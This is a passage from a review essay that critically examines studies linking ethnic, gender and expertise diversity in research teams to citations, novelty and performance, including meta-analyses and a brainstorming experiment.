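| Top 40% and bottom 40% | 5.14% | 23.86% |
| Above and below the median | 3.37% | 15.77% |

The citation gains mostly shrink as the two groups compared become closer in diversity, as one would expect if diversity affected citations. For papers, the "bottom 10%" and "bottom 20%" are the same 45,710 papers, evidently because so many teams have a diversity score of exactly zero. The 10.63% gain is therefore the difference between the most mixed teams and completely uniform ones. For a paper that would otherwise get 20 citations, that is about two more citations, while the gain from the median split is less than one.

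The 47.67% figure for scientists is more striking but less trustworthy. AlShebli and colleagues matched scientists on academic age, number of collaborators, discipline and university ranking, but not on earlier citations, which they had included when matching papers. An already famous scientist attracts collaborators from many countries and also collects more citations, so some of the 47.67% is probably due to fame. The matching also discarded most of the data, since only 16,512 of the 113,883 scientists in the top 10% had a counterpart.

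### What the matching left out

AlShebli and colleagues did not match on funding or international collaboration, both of which are associated with more citations. Grants can also increase a team's ethnic diversity by paying for staff from abroad. International collaboration is probably the more serious omission, because teams that span two countries often include more than one ethnic group.

Mejia and colleagues separated ethnic mixing from international collaboration by comparing each kind of team with teams from one institution and one region of origin. International teams with a single origin were 1.43 to 2.01 times as likely to produce a paper among the 10% most cited, depending on the field. Teams of several origins within one institution were 0.90 to 1.39 times as likely, and the difference was significant in only two of six fields. They didn't adjust for prestige or funding either,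 but their results suggest that much of the apparent gain from ethnic mixing comes with working across borders.

*Collaborating With People Like Me* (Freeman and Huang, 2014) avoids most of that problem by studying authors based in the United States. It covers over 2.5 million papers from 1985 to 2008. People of similar ethnicity wrote together more often than their shares of all authors would predict, and papers with more ethnically similar authors appeared in lower-impact journals and received fewer citations. According to *Ethnic Patterns in Scientific Collaboration* (2014), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, most of this gap arises because co-authors of the same ethnicity tend to have weaker earlier publication records. Authors with many earlier papers probably know more people outside their own group. Freeman and Huang still found a gap after controlling for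 the authors' publication records, which is better evidence that the ethnic mix itself has an effect.

All these studies depend on guessing ethnicity from names. Mejia and colleagues checked their language model against one person's judgement of 300 names, and the two agreed on 76.7%. The model identified every East and Central Asian name but only 31% of South American ones. If every label had the same 76.7% chance of being right, all four labels would be right in only about 35% of four-author teams. Random errors usually weaken a correlation, so they are unlikely to have created the link AlShebli and colleagues found, but errors correlated with prestige or country could bias it in either direction.

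Even a correct ethnicity label can be ambiguous. The program that Mishra and colleagues used would label both a resident of Germany and an American of German descent "German". It has no African category, and it treats a German and a French author as being just as different as a German and an Indian one. Freeman and Huang report in their summary that names from China rose from almost 5% of authors to more than 14%, and that an estimated 85% of the new Chinese co-authors were born in China. "Ethnic diversity" in such data therefore partly measures where people grew up and whom they know there.

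### The sign changes with more controls

Mishra and colleagues analysed 907,024 biomedical papers with two to twelve authors, published between 1991 and 2014. They measured impact with the relative citation ratio, which adjusts a paper's citations for the citation rate in its field. They measured an author's academic age by the number of earlier papers, and expertise by the medical subject headings that the National Library of Medicine had most often assigned to those papers.

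They first related impact to one predictor at a time. The full model included all four kinds of diversity, the controls that AlShebli and colleagues used, and several other controls, including funding, international collaboration, the journal's impact and the paper's novelty.

| Predictor | Coefficient alone | Coefficient in full model |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnic diversity | 0.124 | −0.026 |
| Gender diversity | −0.008 | 0.037 |
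| Age diversity | −0.041 | −0.063 |
| Expertise diversity | 0.069 | 0.014 |
| Journal impact | 0.382 | 0.326 |
| Number of authors | 0.149 | 0.120 |
| Authors' earlier citations | 0.122 | 0.096 |
| Length of abstract | 0.067 | 0.128 |

The model works on a logarithmic scale, so a coefficient of 0.037 means roughly 4% more impact for each one-unit rise in the predictor, leaving aside the squared and interaction terms. Every kind of diversity has a small but statistically significant coefficient, and significance is easy to reach with 900,000 papers. The length of the abstract has a coefficient about twice that of any diversity measure. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the main practical drivers of impact are journals, team size, the authors' earlier citations and prominent institutions.

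Taken alone, ethnic diversity has a positive coefficient here too, so the two studies largely agree on the raw pattern, but they disagree once other factors are held equal. Across 81 reasonable versions of their model, Mishra and colleagues found a median coefficient of −0.037 for ethnic diversity, and the coefficient was significant in 75 of them. They also found that the association between ethnic diversity and impact improves with team size and may become positive in teams of seven or more authors, so a single estimate for all teams may hide a change of sign.

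### Should researchers hold the journal fixed?

Journal standing is the strongest predictor in the full model and also the most debatable control, because a journal accepts a paper after the team has written it. If mixed teams write better papers, some of the benefit will be publication in better journals, and a model that compares papers in journals of equal standing will leave out that part.

Suppose 40% of mixed teams' papers and 20% of uniform teams' papers get into top journals, where papers average 30 citations, and the rest go to ordinary journals, where papers average 10. Mixed teams then average 18 citations and uniform teams 14. Mixing adds four citations on average, but a model that controls for journal would show no effect, because mixed and uniform teams have the same average within each kind of journal. Freeman and Huang's finding that homophilous teams publish in lower-impact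 journals fits this pattern.

It also fits the opposite explanation. Well-known authors at rich universities get into prestigious journals more easily and also have more varied collaborators. In that case, the journal is a proxy for advantages that the database doesn't record, and controlling for it removes a real bias. A regression can't separate how much of the journal's role belongs to each explanation, so it is sensible to report estimates both with and without the journal. The estimate without it includes any benefit that comes through better placement, while the estimate with it measures whether diversity matters among papers in similar journals. The same applies to controlling for novelty, since more novel ideas are supposed to be one of the benefits of a mixed team.

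Mishra and colleagues took all their papers from the 40 journals with the most papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Their analysis therefore could not measure any effect of diversity on whether a paper reaches one of these journals. For ethnic diversity, their result is good reason to doubt a large general benefit, but weak evidence of harm.

### Broad expertise, close together

Mishra and colleagues also split their measure of expertise into Stirling's three properties: variety, balance and disparity. As variety, the number of topics a paper's authors had worked on, increased, impact first fell slightly and then rose. Greater balance, a more even spread across topics, went with lower impact throughout. So did greater disparity, the distance between topics in the tree of subject headings, except in a handful of papers at the extreme. The best-cited teams covered many topics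 but concentrated on a few closely related ones. Mishra and colleagues suggest that people from distant specialities struggle to communicate and to agree on methods.

This is hard to reconcile with the paper's headline finding that expertise diversity is positive. The combined index correlates at 0.83 with disparity, yet their coefficients have opposite signs in the models. The index's coefficient is only 0.014, and the association weakens as teams grow. The three separate results are more informative, and they don't support assembling a team from the most distant fields.

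### Whose new ideas get taken up

Citations are a fair measure of a team's work only if other researchers treat equally good work alike. Hofstra, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Diversity–Innovation Paradox in Science*, using about 1.2 million US doctoral dissertations filed between 1977 and 2015. Each dissertation has one author, so the results concern what people from different groups contribute, not whether mixed teams are more inventive.

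Hofstra and colleagues picked out the characteristic terms of each research topic with a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Each abstract contained about 56 of these concepts on average. They counted a "new link" when two concepts first appeared in the same abstract, after filtering out pairs likely to be accidental. For example, one dissertation was the first to connect "HIV" with "monkeys". The median dissertation introduced four new links, and about a fifth introduced none. To measure uptake, they counted how often later dissertations used each new link. About half were never used again.

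The study compared students within the same university, discipline and graduation year, inferring gender from first names and race mainly from surnames. Students whose gender or race was rarer in their discipline introduced more new links. Women also introduced more than men, and nonwhite students more than white students. Later dissertations took up white men's links most often, and those of women and nonwhite students less often. Uptake had no clear relation to how rare a student's racial group was in the discipline.

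Part of the gender gap is related to how distant the linked concepts are. Hofstra and colleagues measured this with embedding distance and found that women linked slightly more distant concepts, and that later dissertations used distant links far less.

New links and high uptake both raised a student's chance of a research career, but by less for students from underrepresented groups. Hofstra and colleagues counted graduates as research faculty if they later supervised a doctorate in the database. The relative gap in this probability between a discipline's minority and majority genders was 3.5% at the median number of new links and 9.5% at two standard deviations above it. For uptake, the gap widened from 4.3% to 15%. Holding both measures constant, students from underrepresented racial groups had 25% lower odds of becoming research faculty.

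Hofstra and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign that minorities' ideas are undervalued. In *Diverse Identities Are Irrelevant to Science*, the psychologist John Staddon objects that they never checked whether the new links were scientifically valid. He argues that most guesses in science are wrong, so a surplus of new combinations with little uptake might just contain more bad ones. His essay is an opinion piece, and it also claims that identity contributes nothing to science, which he supports mainly with historical anecdotes. But his narrower point is a good one, because uptake can't be both the measure of an idea's worth and the evidence that others undervalue it.

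Differences in research topic are another possible explanation that doesn't involve bias. *Intersectional inequalities in science*, an analysis of millions of papers, found that scientists' race and gender are strongly related to the topics they study. Hofstra and colleagues adjusted only for discipline, but two students in the same discipline may work on topics that very different numbers of researchers follow.

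### Comparing the uptake of the same idea

Cheng and Weinberg (2021), in *Marginalized and Overlooked?*, avoided both objections. They identified 3,427 terms that became very widely used in biomedicine after US scientists introduced them between 1980 and 2008. They then traced who had published with whom to determine which of an idea's originators was closest to each potential user.

Suppose a man and a woman introduce a new laboratory method together. Two other researchers could use it, one who has published with a collaborator of the woman and one who has published with a collaborator of the man. If researchers close to the man adopt the method more often, its quality and topic can't explain the difference, because both groups are choosing whether to use the same method. Cheng and Weinberg also accounted for differences in how readily researchers adopt new ideas.

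Ideas from mostly male teams had a 25% higher adoption rate after five years than ideas from mostly female teams, partly because women had fewer close connections to potential users. But even within one or two steps in the network, men were less likely to adopt an idea when the nearest originator was a woman. The gap persisted when Cheng and Weinberg accounted for the originator's prominence and the journal's standing.

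For gender, this is strong evidence against an explanation based only on quality. The evidence is weaker for race and ethnicity. Cheng and Weinberg report similar gaps for underrepresented minorities, but in their baseline regressions the lower adoption of ideas closest to an Asian or Hispanic originator was no longer significant after the full adjustments. The baseline gender gap also disappeared, and appeared only when they let it vary with network distance. Their sample contains only ideas that became extremely popular, so it provides little evidence about the ordinary links in the dissertations that Hofstra and colleagues studied.

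The other half of the paradox, that underrepresented groups introduce more novelty, depends on how researchers define novelty. *The Innovation Recognition Paradox* (Biliotti, Riccaboni and colleagues, 2026) analysed 261,452 papers by single authors in the United States. It measured unexpected combinations of concepts separately from unexpected combinations of cited journals, and the journal measure is closer to that of Uzzi and colleagues. Women scored higher on journal combinations, while men scored higher on concept combinations by a smaller margin. The result for concepts contradicts Hofstra and colleagues, who measured that type of novelty, though they used doctoral abstracts, which have not passed through reviewers as published papers have. The study kept only white and Hispanic names, where guesses about gender are most reliable, so it can't show whether the finding on race holds.

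They also found that women's papers appeared in lower-impact journals than equally unexpected papers by men. They blame a reward system that undervalues work across disciplines, but the gap was practically the same for both kinds of novelty, which suggests that the cause is the author's gender or something associated with it. Whatever the cause, a journal's standing is an uneven measure of quality. Controlling for it, as Mishra and colleagues did, may correct for part of the unequal treatment but also hide part of the benefit.

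## Mixed-gender teams, and what experiments add to citation data

The large studies of ethnic diversity also measured gender diversity, but the results were weaker and less consistent. AlShebli and colleagues found no significant link between gender diversity and citations in most fields, while Mishra and colleagues found a small positive one in biomedicine. The strongest evidence for mixed-gender teams also comes from medicine. In *Gender-diverse teams produce more novel and higher-impact scientific ideas*, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2022; not the Yang and colleagues who study agent teams) analysed 6.6 million papers published in more than 15,000 medical journals from 2000 to 2019. They concluded that teams of men and women write more novel and more highly cited papers than same-gender teams, and that the advantage is larger in teams closer to an even split.

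A program inferred each author's gender from their name. It classified 42.3% of authors as women, close to the 43% of faculty who were women in a census of US medical schools. Errors on individual names can cancel out in the total, so the match is weak evidence of how many teams the program classified correctly.

### Fewer mixed teams than chance would produce

About 60% of four-author teams included both men and women in 2000, and about 70% did in 2019. To estimate how many mixed teams would form by chance, Yang and colleagues built a null model by shuffling authors at random, much as AlShebli and colleagues shuffled ethnicity labels. The model swaps only men and women who work in the same country, began publishing in the same year and have published the same number of papers. At every team size, mixed teams were rarer in the real data than in the simulation, by up to 17%.

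The swap does not hold specialty fixed, which matters if men and women work in different parts of medicine. Suppose two specialties of equal size were 80% and 20% women. If teams of four formed at random within each specialty, 59% would be mixed, compared with 88% if they formed at random across both. The comparison would show a shortfall of a third even though nobody had chosen a colleague by gender. The 17% therefore probably includes some sorting into specialties as well as a preference for colleagues of one's own gender.

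### How big the advantage is

Yang and colleagues measured novelty mainly with the journal-pair method of Uzzi and colleagues. Brian Uzzi and Benjamin Jones worked on both studies. As a check, Yang and colleagues also measured the Rao–Stirling diversity of the subjects of each paper's references. They counted a paper as high-impact if it was among the 5% most cited of its year.

Among large teams, with roughly six authors or more, 48% of papers by mixed-gender teams were novel, compared with 44% of papers by same-gender teams. That is a relative advantage of 9.1%, though the paper's discussion section gives a figure of up to 7%. Mixed-gender teams' papers were also more often high-impact, at 10.2% compared with 8.9%. This is a relative advantage of 14.6%, or about 13 more high-impact papers per 1,000.

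They also scored each team's gender balance with Shannon entropy, and both novelty and impact rose with this score. They fitted a straight line, so this analysis could not have found a peak between single-gender and balanced teams. Entropy also rises steeply at first. A team of five men and one woman already scores 0.65 out of 1, so the line predicts that it gets almost two thirds of the gain a balanced team would have over an all-male one.

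In separate analyses of 45 medical subfields, the link between mixed-gender teams and novelty was positive in 43 and significant in 29. The link with impact was positive in 30 and significant in 24. Papers by mixed teams led by women were more novel than those by mixed teams led by men but had fewer citations, similar to the pattern Hofstra and colleagues found in dissertations.

### Comparing researchers with themselves

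If 42% of authors are women and teams form at random, only about 4% of six-author teams would have a single gender. Same-gender teams of that size are more common in practice, and they may well cluster in particular countries and specialties, so the choice of controls matters a good deal. Yang and colleagues adjusted for team size, year, institutional prestige, journal quality, and the authors' earlier citations and career age.

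The analysis also used individual fixed effects, which in effect compare a researcher's papers with other papers by the same researcher. This is the best feature of the design. If Dr Lee is talented, well known and employed by a famous hospital, all her papers benefit, so those advantages cannot explain why her mixed-team papers do better than her same-gender ones. None of the studies of ethnic diversity in the previous section made this comparison.

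Members of mixed teams also had more varied expertise and career ages than members of same-gender teams, came from more countries, knew more people outside the team and had worked together less often before. Adding these traits to the regressions made the coefficients for mixed teams smaller but did not reduce them to zero. Yang and colleagues also considered whether mixed teams simply attract citations from both men and women, since researchers tend to cite their own gender. All-male, all-female and mixed teams all cited mixed teams more than same-gender teams, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

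A fixed effect for each researcher can't remove differences between that researcher's projects. Suppose Dr Lee writes ten papers, five from a large funded trial with openly advertised posts and five from side projects with old friends. The trial papers average 30 citations and the side projects average 10, whoever the authors are. Four of the trial papers have mixed teams, but only one of the side projects does. Her mixed-team papers then average (4 × 30 + 10) / 5 = 26 citations and her same-gender ones average 14, although the gender mix has no effect on citations. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the "noncausal nature of our study".

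### The inverted U, and why a skewed field could produce one

Zhang, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *Is Higher Team Gender Diversity Correlated with Better Scientific Impact?*, looked for a peak and found one far from an even split. They studied 14,004 co-authored papers from the three main conferences in natural language processing, where 22% of authors are women, and 14,113 from journals in library and information science, where 36% are. Their measure of gender diversity, B, is Gini impurity under another name (the Blau index), so an even split scores 0.5. For natural language processing they estimated

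ln(citations in two years + 1) = 0.844B − 2.288B² + terms for the control variables.

The curve rises to a peak at B = 0.844 / (2 × 2.288) = 0.184, where one gender makes up about 10% of the authors, and then falls. In library science the peak is at about 11%, although the rising part of that curve is only weakly significant. Zhang and colleagues conclude that teams do best when one gender makes up 5% to 15% of the authors. They argue that a smaller minority goes unheard and a larger one forms a rival subgroup.

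Simple arithmetic casts doubt on this reading, because small teams cannot have a small minority:

| Authors | Least balanced mixed team | Minority share | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 and 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2 and 1 | 33% | 0.44 |
| 4 | 3 and 1 | 25% | 0.38 |
| 6 | 5 and 1 | 17% | 0.28 |
| 7 | 6 and 1 | 14% | 0.24 |
| 10 | 9 and 1 | 10% | 0.18 |

A share of 5% to 15% requires at least seven authors, but most co-authored papers in both fields have two to four. Only teams of ten or more can fall between B = 0 and the peak. For teams of two to four, the fitted curve predicts no benefit. A team of three men and one woman would get as many citations as a single-gender team, and a mixed pair would get about 14% fewer than a single-gender pair.

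Larger teams also get more citations, and Zhang and colleagues controlled for size only by whether a team had at least six members. Their model therefore doesn't distinguish teams of two from teams of five, or teams of six from teams of twenty. Among mixed teams, B tends to be lower when the team is larger, so citations would fall as B rises even if gender made no difference.

A field's gender imbalance makes this problem worse. If 22% of authors are women and teams form at random, 24% of ten-author teams have exactly one woman and only 4% have five, so balanced teams are nearly always small. If half the authors are women, 25% of ten-author teams are evenly split and only 2% have a lone man or woman. This may be partly why results from medicine, where the numbers of men and women are more even, seem to favour balanced teams.

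In a field with few women, the effect of gender balance is also hard to separate from the effect of having more women on a team. In natural language processing, moving from 10% to 50% of one gender nearly always means adding women. Cheng and Weinberg found that researchers seem to take up women's ideas less readily, so a balanced team could lose citations for reasons unrelated to how well its members work together. Zhang and colleagues found the same peak with five-year citations and with entropy in place of B, but neither check accounts for team size or the treatment of women's papers.

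### Leaders and supporters

A team's overall gender balance does not show who did what. *The Effect of Gender Diversity on Scientific Team Impact* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used the author contribution statements required by PLOS, an open-access publisher. It classed authors who conceived, designed, supervised or wrote the work as leaders, and those who carried out, helped with or commented on it as support. Many authors were classed as both. The sample was 133,858 papers from 2007 to 2015, mostly biomedical.

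Papers by gender-balanced teams received about 6% more citations over five years than papers by single-gender teams. Adding gender diversity to the model raised the share of citation variation it explained from 12.85% to 12.92%. The link is statistically clear in a sample of this size, but almost useless for predicting how many citations a particular paper will get.

Zhao and colleagues also found an inverted U for each role, with peaks at entropies of 0.51 for leaders and 0.64 for support (minorities of about 11% and 16%). They controlled for team size more carefully than Zhang and colleagues did, by counting the authors, but the location of the peaks is still suspect because a leadership group with an 11% minority needs at least nine leaders.

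Their results for the two roles together are more useful. Mixed support groups were associated with more citations in both small and large teams. Mixed leadership was associated with about 4% fewer citations in teams of up to six, and had no significant association in larger ones. Of the nine combinations, teams with only women leading and only men in support did best, with about 20% more citations than teams mixed in both roles, though this estimate is imprecise (95% interval from about 7% to 34%). The regressions also don't account for team members' earlier success, so the advantage may arise because women who lead all-male support groups are unusually accomplished.

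### Economics, management and ecology

In economics and management, most of the apparent citation advantage of mixed-gender teams disappears after controlling for other differences between teams. Maddi and Gingras (2020), in *Gender diversity in research teams and citation impact in Economics and Management*, studied 317,234 articles from 2008 to 2018. Papers by mixed teams had 10% to 20% more citations than the world average. Those teams were also more international. In economics, 40% of their papers had authors in several countries, compared with 24% of papers by men only.

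Maddi and Gingras then adjusted for the numbers of authors and countries, the specialty and the journal. After this adjustment, citations of all-male and mixed teams in economics no longer differed significantly. In management, all-male teams trailed mixed teams by about 4% of the citations of an average paper. All-female teams trailed by slightly more in both fields. Adjusting for the journal may hide part of a real benefit of mixed teams, as with ethnic diversity. The earlier studies they review also have inconsistent results. One study of 25,000 management papers found no link between gender diversity and citations. In another, journals accepted papers by mixed teams slightly more often, but those papers received slightly fewer citations.

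The largest figure comes from a much smaller sample. *Gender-Heterogeneous Working Groups Produce Higher Quality Science* (Campbell, Mehtani and colleagues, 2013) covers about 200 papers by groups of ecologists who met at a US centre to combine existing data. Mixed-gender author teams had 34% more citations than single-gender ones according to the abstract, but the results section gives a gap of 87% for papers with at least one woman author. The paper does not explain why the two figures differ.

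Campbell and colleagues adjusted for the journal's standing and the paper's age but did not list the number of authors among their controls. Team size could account for much of the gap, because larger teams collect more citations and are more likely to include a woman. If 20% of ecologists were women, a random team of three would include at least one woman 49% of the time and a team of ten 89% of the time. They also found that citations fell as the share of women rose, and took this as a sign that diversity matters rather than the presence of one gender. But team size would produce the same pattern, since one woman is half of a pair and a tenth of a team of ten. They found only two papers by all-female teams from the final three years, so they could not properly compare mixed teams with all-female ones.

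### Groups that did not choose themselves

Researchers can remove self-selection by deciding who works with whom. *Revisiting the Effects of Gender Diversity in Small Groups on Divergent Thinking* (Peter, Michinov and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment of this kind with 2,261 business students at 64 French vocational high schools. A program randomly sorted classmates into 711 groups of three or four. Each group had ten minutes in a chat window to list new uses for a box, which was cardboard in half the schools and metal in the others. Names appeared beside the messages, so everyone could see the group's gender mix.

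Four trained coders counted each student's distinct ideas and the categories they covered (such as furniture or clothing), and assessed the ideas' originality. The table shows the estimated scores relative to all-women groups. An asterisk marks a significant difference.

| Group | Groups in sample | Number of ideas | Categories | Originality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 104 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
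| One man, two or three women | 288 | 0.85* | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Two men and two women | 46 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| All men | 53 | 0.80* | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| One woman, two or three men | 220 | 0.73* | 0.87* | 0.76* |

No kind of mixed group beat the all-women groups, and groups with a single woman did worst on every measure. Peter and colleagues think that being the only woman or man makes gender conspicuous and divides the group. All-male groups had no advantage with the metal box, which the researchers had chosen because people saw it as the more masculine object.

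It is less clear that the mix itself caused these differences. Women may have produced more ideas than men in this task. The number of ideas rises with the share of women at every step except from no women to one, and the intervals for those two kinds of group overlap widely. Participants were also randomly assigned to groups only within their classes, so groups with a single woman came mostly from classes with few women, which may have differed in other ways. Even so, an experiment of this size should have revealed a large general benefit of mixing, and it didn't. However, listing uses for a box is very different from research, and these groups had no time to learn how to work together.

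### What 615 reports add up to

A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of many studies, and about a dozen on diversity and team performance have appeared since 2000. *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) is the largest, with 2,638 results from 615 reports. It was a registered report, so the researchers committed to their hypotheses and methods before they had the results. They searched in 13 languages.

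They expressed each result as a correlation, from −1 to 1, and decided in advance to call anything between −0.1 and 0.1 insubstantial, because a correlation that small explains less than 1% of the variation in performance.

| Kind of diversity | Examples | Average correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | Gender, age, ethnicity | 0.014 | 0.001 to 0.026 |
| Cognitive | Education, personality, values | 0.020 | 0.001 to 0.039 |
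| Job-related | Function, length of service | 0.042 | 0.025 to 0.058 |

All three averages are positive but tiny. If diversity and performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.014 means that 50.4% of teams with above-average demographic diversity also perform above average, compared with 50% by chance. For job-related diversity the figure is 51.3%. Gender diversity alone also had a statistically significant but insubstantial positive link to performance. Wallrich and colleagues suspect that employers who recruit from both genders make better use of the available talent, which would be a benefit of fair hiring more than of mixing genders within a team.

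Earlier meta-analyses were less favourable to demographic diversity. In 2011, Bell and colleagues reported that gender and ethnic diversity went with slightly worse performance, especially on innovation, but only in workplaces, not in laboratory studies. In 2012, van Dijk and colleagues found averages of −0.02 for demographic diversity and 0.05 for job-related diversity. Hülsheger and colleagues had found values further from zero in 2009, 0.15 for job-relevant and −0.13 for background diversity, but from only 23 results. The advantage of job-related diversity has held up fairly well, while the slightly negative average for demographic diversity has since risen to just above zero.

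The averages hide wide variation. For demographic diversity, Wallrich and colleagues estimate that 80% of true correlations lie between −0.18 and 0.21, so a mixed team may do noticeably better in one setting and noticeably worse in another. They tested what might explain the differences:

- **Research and creative work.** The overall correlation was 0.058 for research and development teams and 0.020 for others. For creative outcomes the figures were almost the same. The gain came from job-related diversity in the first case and from job-related and cognitive diversity in the second.
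- **Complex tasks.** Complexity strengthened the link for cognitive and job-related diversity but not for demographic diversity.
- **National culture.** The link was more positive in countries where people accept less inequality of power, perhaps because junior members speak up more readily.
- **Who judges performance.** Demographically mixed teams did slightly better on objective measures than in people's ratings. For job-related diversity it was the other way round.

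None of these conditions raised an average above 0.1. Wallrich and colleagues could not test two of the most popular explanations because too few studies recorded whether members felt safe to speak or whether the organisation valued diversity.

Journals also appear to publish significant negative results on demographic diversity only about a third as often as expected, which would make the average of 0.014 slightly too high. Nearly half of the results concern management teams, and few of the studies were experiments. Wallrich and colleagues also warn about reported inverted U-shapes. Of 33 reports that tested for a curve, only one properly checked that performance rises before the peak and falls after it. Most of the others relied on a significant squared term, as Zhang and colleagues do, but a curve that merely flattens out can also produce one.

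### How large an effect the evidence supports

The 14.6% figure from medicine and the correlation of 0.014 describe links of about the same size, though they look contradictory. If between half and nine tenths of large medical teams are mixed, hit rates of 10.2% and 8.9% amount to a correlation of between 0.013 and 0.022. A relative advantage in a rare outcome can look large even when the gender mix explains almost none of the variation between papers.

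The best studies support an average citation advantage of a few per cent for mixed-gender teams, perhaps as much as 6% in biomedicine and close to nothing in economics. Part of this advantage probably comes from the projects and people that mixed teams attract. The effect of the mix itself could be zero, and I don't expect it to exceed a few per cent. The brainstorming experiment gives no sign of a larger benefit, and it suggests that being the only woman in a group may be a disadvantage. An effect this small is a poor basis for choosing a team's members, and the 5% to 15% range is an even worse basis. Wallrich and colleagues point out that the moral and legal case for equal opportunities does not depend on these numbers.

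## Teams of mixed disciplines, new collaborators and different sizes

Wallrich and colleagues found that differences in people's jobs had a slightly stronger link with performance than differences in gender, age or ethnicity. Designers of agent teams draw heavily on research into job-related differences, especially studies of unusual combinations of knowledge, mixed expertise, new collaborators and team size. Most of these studies cover hundreds of thousands of papers or more, but they measured very different things, and some did not measure how mixed the teams were.

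### Unusual references in conventional papers

Uzzi and colleagues found the highest hit rate, 9.11%, among papers with mostly conventional journal pairings and a few unusual ones. The threshold for "conventional" was high, since half of all papers from the 1990s had a median z-score above 99.5 and only 2.67% had a median below zero. Impact peaked between the 85th and 95th percentiles of conventionality, whether or not a paper also had unusual pairings and however many authors it had.

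Only 6.7% of papers combined high conventionality with unusual pairings, so they made up about 12% of all hits despite their high hit rate. About half of all hits came from highly conventional papers without unusual pairings. Their hit rate was lower, at 5.82%, but there were far more of them. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) reproduced the pattern in two databases and across several decades.

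These results describe reference lists, not the people on the team. An immunologist who reads widely can produce an unusual list, and a team from five departments may cite only immunology papers.

A team that crosses disciplines may be combining them in a way that is no longer new. *Benefits and detriments of interdisciplinarity on early career scientists' performance* gives the example of solid-state physics combined with chemistry and engineering.

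### Surprise as improbability

Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, built a model that predicts which combinations of keywords and which combinations of cited journals will appear in the next year's papers. They measured a paper's novelty by how improbable its combinations were under the model, with separate scores for keywords (the paper's contents) and cited journals (its contexts).

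The model gives every keyword or journal a set of shares, adding up to 1, across hidden dimensions that roughly match scientific fields. It also gives each a popularity score. The expected number of papers that use a combination is the chance that all its items belong to the same dimension, multiplied by the items' popularity scores. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the combination's probability, so unlikely combinations score high.

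In an invented example with two dimensions and equally popular journals, two cardiology journals have shares of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2), and an optics journal has (0.1, 0.9). The chance that the two cardiology journals belong together is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. For the first cardiology journal and the optics journal, it is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The model therefore predicts the cardiology pair about four times as often. With natural logarithms, the surprise is 0.30 for the cardiology pair and 1.71 for the cardiology-optics pair.

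To test the model, Shi and Evans trained it on papers up to a given year. They compared a set of keywords from a paper published the following year with a random set of the same size. The model gave the real set a higher likelihood 98% of the time in biomedicine and 97% in physics. This is an easy test, because most random sets of keywords make no sense together. Shi and Evans acknowledge that it does not measure how well the model predicts everything that scientists publish.

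Shi and Evans counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 10% most cited of its year. Among about ten million biomedical papers, those with the most surprising keywords were about twice as likely as a random paper to be hits, and those with the most surprising journals about four times as likely. Papers at the top on both scores were about five times as likely, so nearly half of them were hits. They divided each score into 30 equal bands and found almost no correlation between the two, so only about one paper in 900 was in the top band for both.

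Surprise also rises with the length of a list of journals. Adding a third cardiology journal with shares of (0.9, 0.1) to the first two lowers the chance from 0.74 to 0.65, even though the new journal is not unusual. If papers that cite many journals also get more citations for other reasons, part of the link between surprise and impact comes from list length.

### Outsiders who publish in distant fields

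Shi and Evans then asked where surprising papers come from, using three scores based on the journals in which the authors had published before:

- Career novelty measures how improbable the combination of journals in one scientist's career is, averaged over the authors.
- Team novelty measures the same for all the authors' journals pooled together.
- Expedition novelty is the average distance between the authors' earlier journals and the journal that published the new paper.

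A group of physicists with narrow careers who solve a cell biology problem and publish the solution in a cell biology journal would score low on the first two and high on the third.

Expedition novelty was the best predictor of a hit. Papers with the highest scores were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be hits, and the link held even for authors with ordinary careers in ordinary teams. The chance of a hit rose only gradually with team novelty, the score closest to what people mean by an interdisciplinary team, so the study gives weaker support for mixing disciplines within a team. Shi and Evans conclude that the most surprising successes come more from scientists who travel to another field than from mixed teams.

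The comparison is probably fair to team novelty, and may even favor it. Team novelty grows with every new journal in the pool, so it is higher for large and experienced teams, which get more citations anyway. Expedition novelty doesn't have this advantage because it is an average.

But the journal's standing could explain some of the link between expedition novelty and citations. A general journal such as *Nature* may be far from the specialist journals in which most authors have published, and its papers collect many citations. Shi and Evans's regression on the three scores did not control for the journal's standing. They also saw only papers that had passed peer review. If reviewers are harder on outsiders, the outsiders' papers that get published will be unusually good, and a scientist who ventures into a distant field should expect worse odds than these results suggest.

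### Teams of mixed expertise

Zheng, Li and Wang (2022), in *Expertise diversity of teams predicts originality and long-term impact*, measured a team's diversity directly from its authors' publication records. They counted the papers each author had already published in each field. The distance between two authors is √(2 − 2s), where s is the similarity of their records, from 0 to 1. Records in different fields count as more similar when papers in those fields cite other fields in similar proportions. A team's expertise diversity is the average distance over all pairs of authors.

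In their illustration, one author has 3, 4 and 1 papers in three fields and the other has 2, 1 and 4. If the fields had nothing in common, the similarity s between the two authors would be 0.60 and the distance 0.90. If every pair of fields had a similarity of 0.5, s would rise to 0.88 and the distance would fall to 0.49. The measure thus includes disparity, or how different the fields are, which Gini impurity leaves out. It can also be calculated before the team has written anything, unlike measures based on the paper's references.

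Zheng and colleagues could score expertise diversity only for papers with at least two authors who had five or more earlier papers, which gave them 11.0 million. The score leaves out less experienced authors, so a paper by a professor and four first-year doctoral students has no score. The researchers sorted teams of the same size into five equal groups by score and counted citations after two, five and ten years.

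Two years after publication, expertise diversity made no significant difference to citations. After five years, more diverse teams had moderately more citations if they had four or more authors. After ten, they had more at every team size, and the gap was largest for big teams. Among teams of five or more, papers by the most diverse fifth averaged 31.0 citations, 40.9% more than papers by the least diverse fifth. For papers from the 1980s, the gap was even wider after 20 and 30 years. Nearly all of the extra citations came from other fields.

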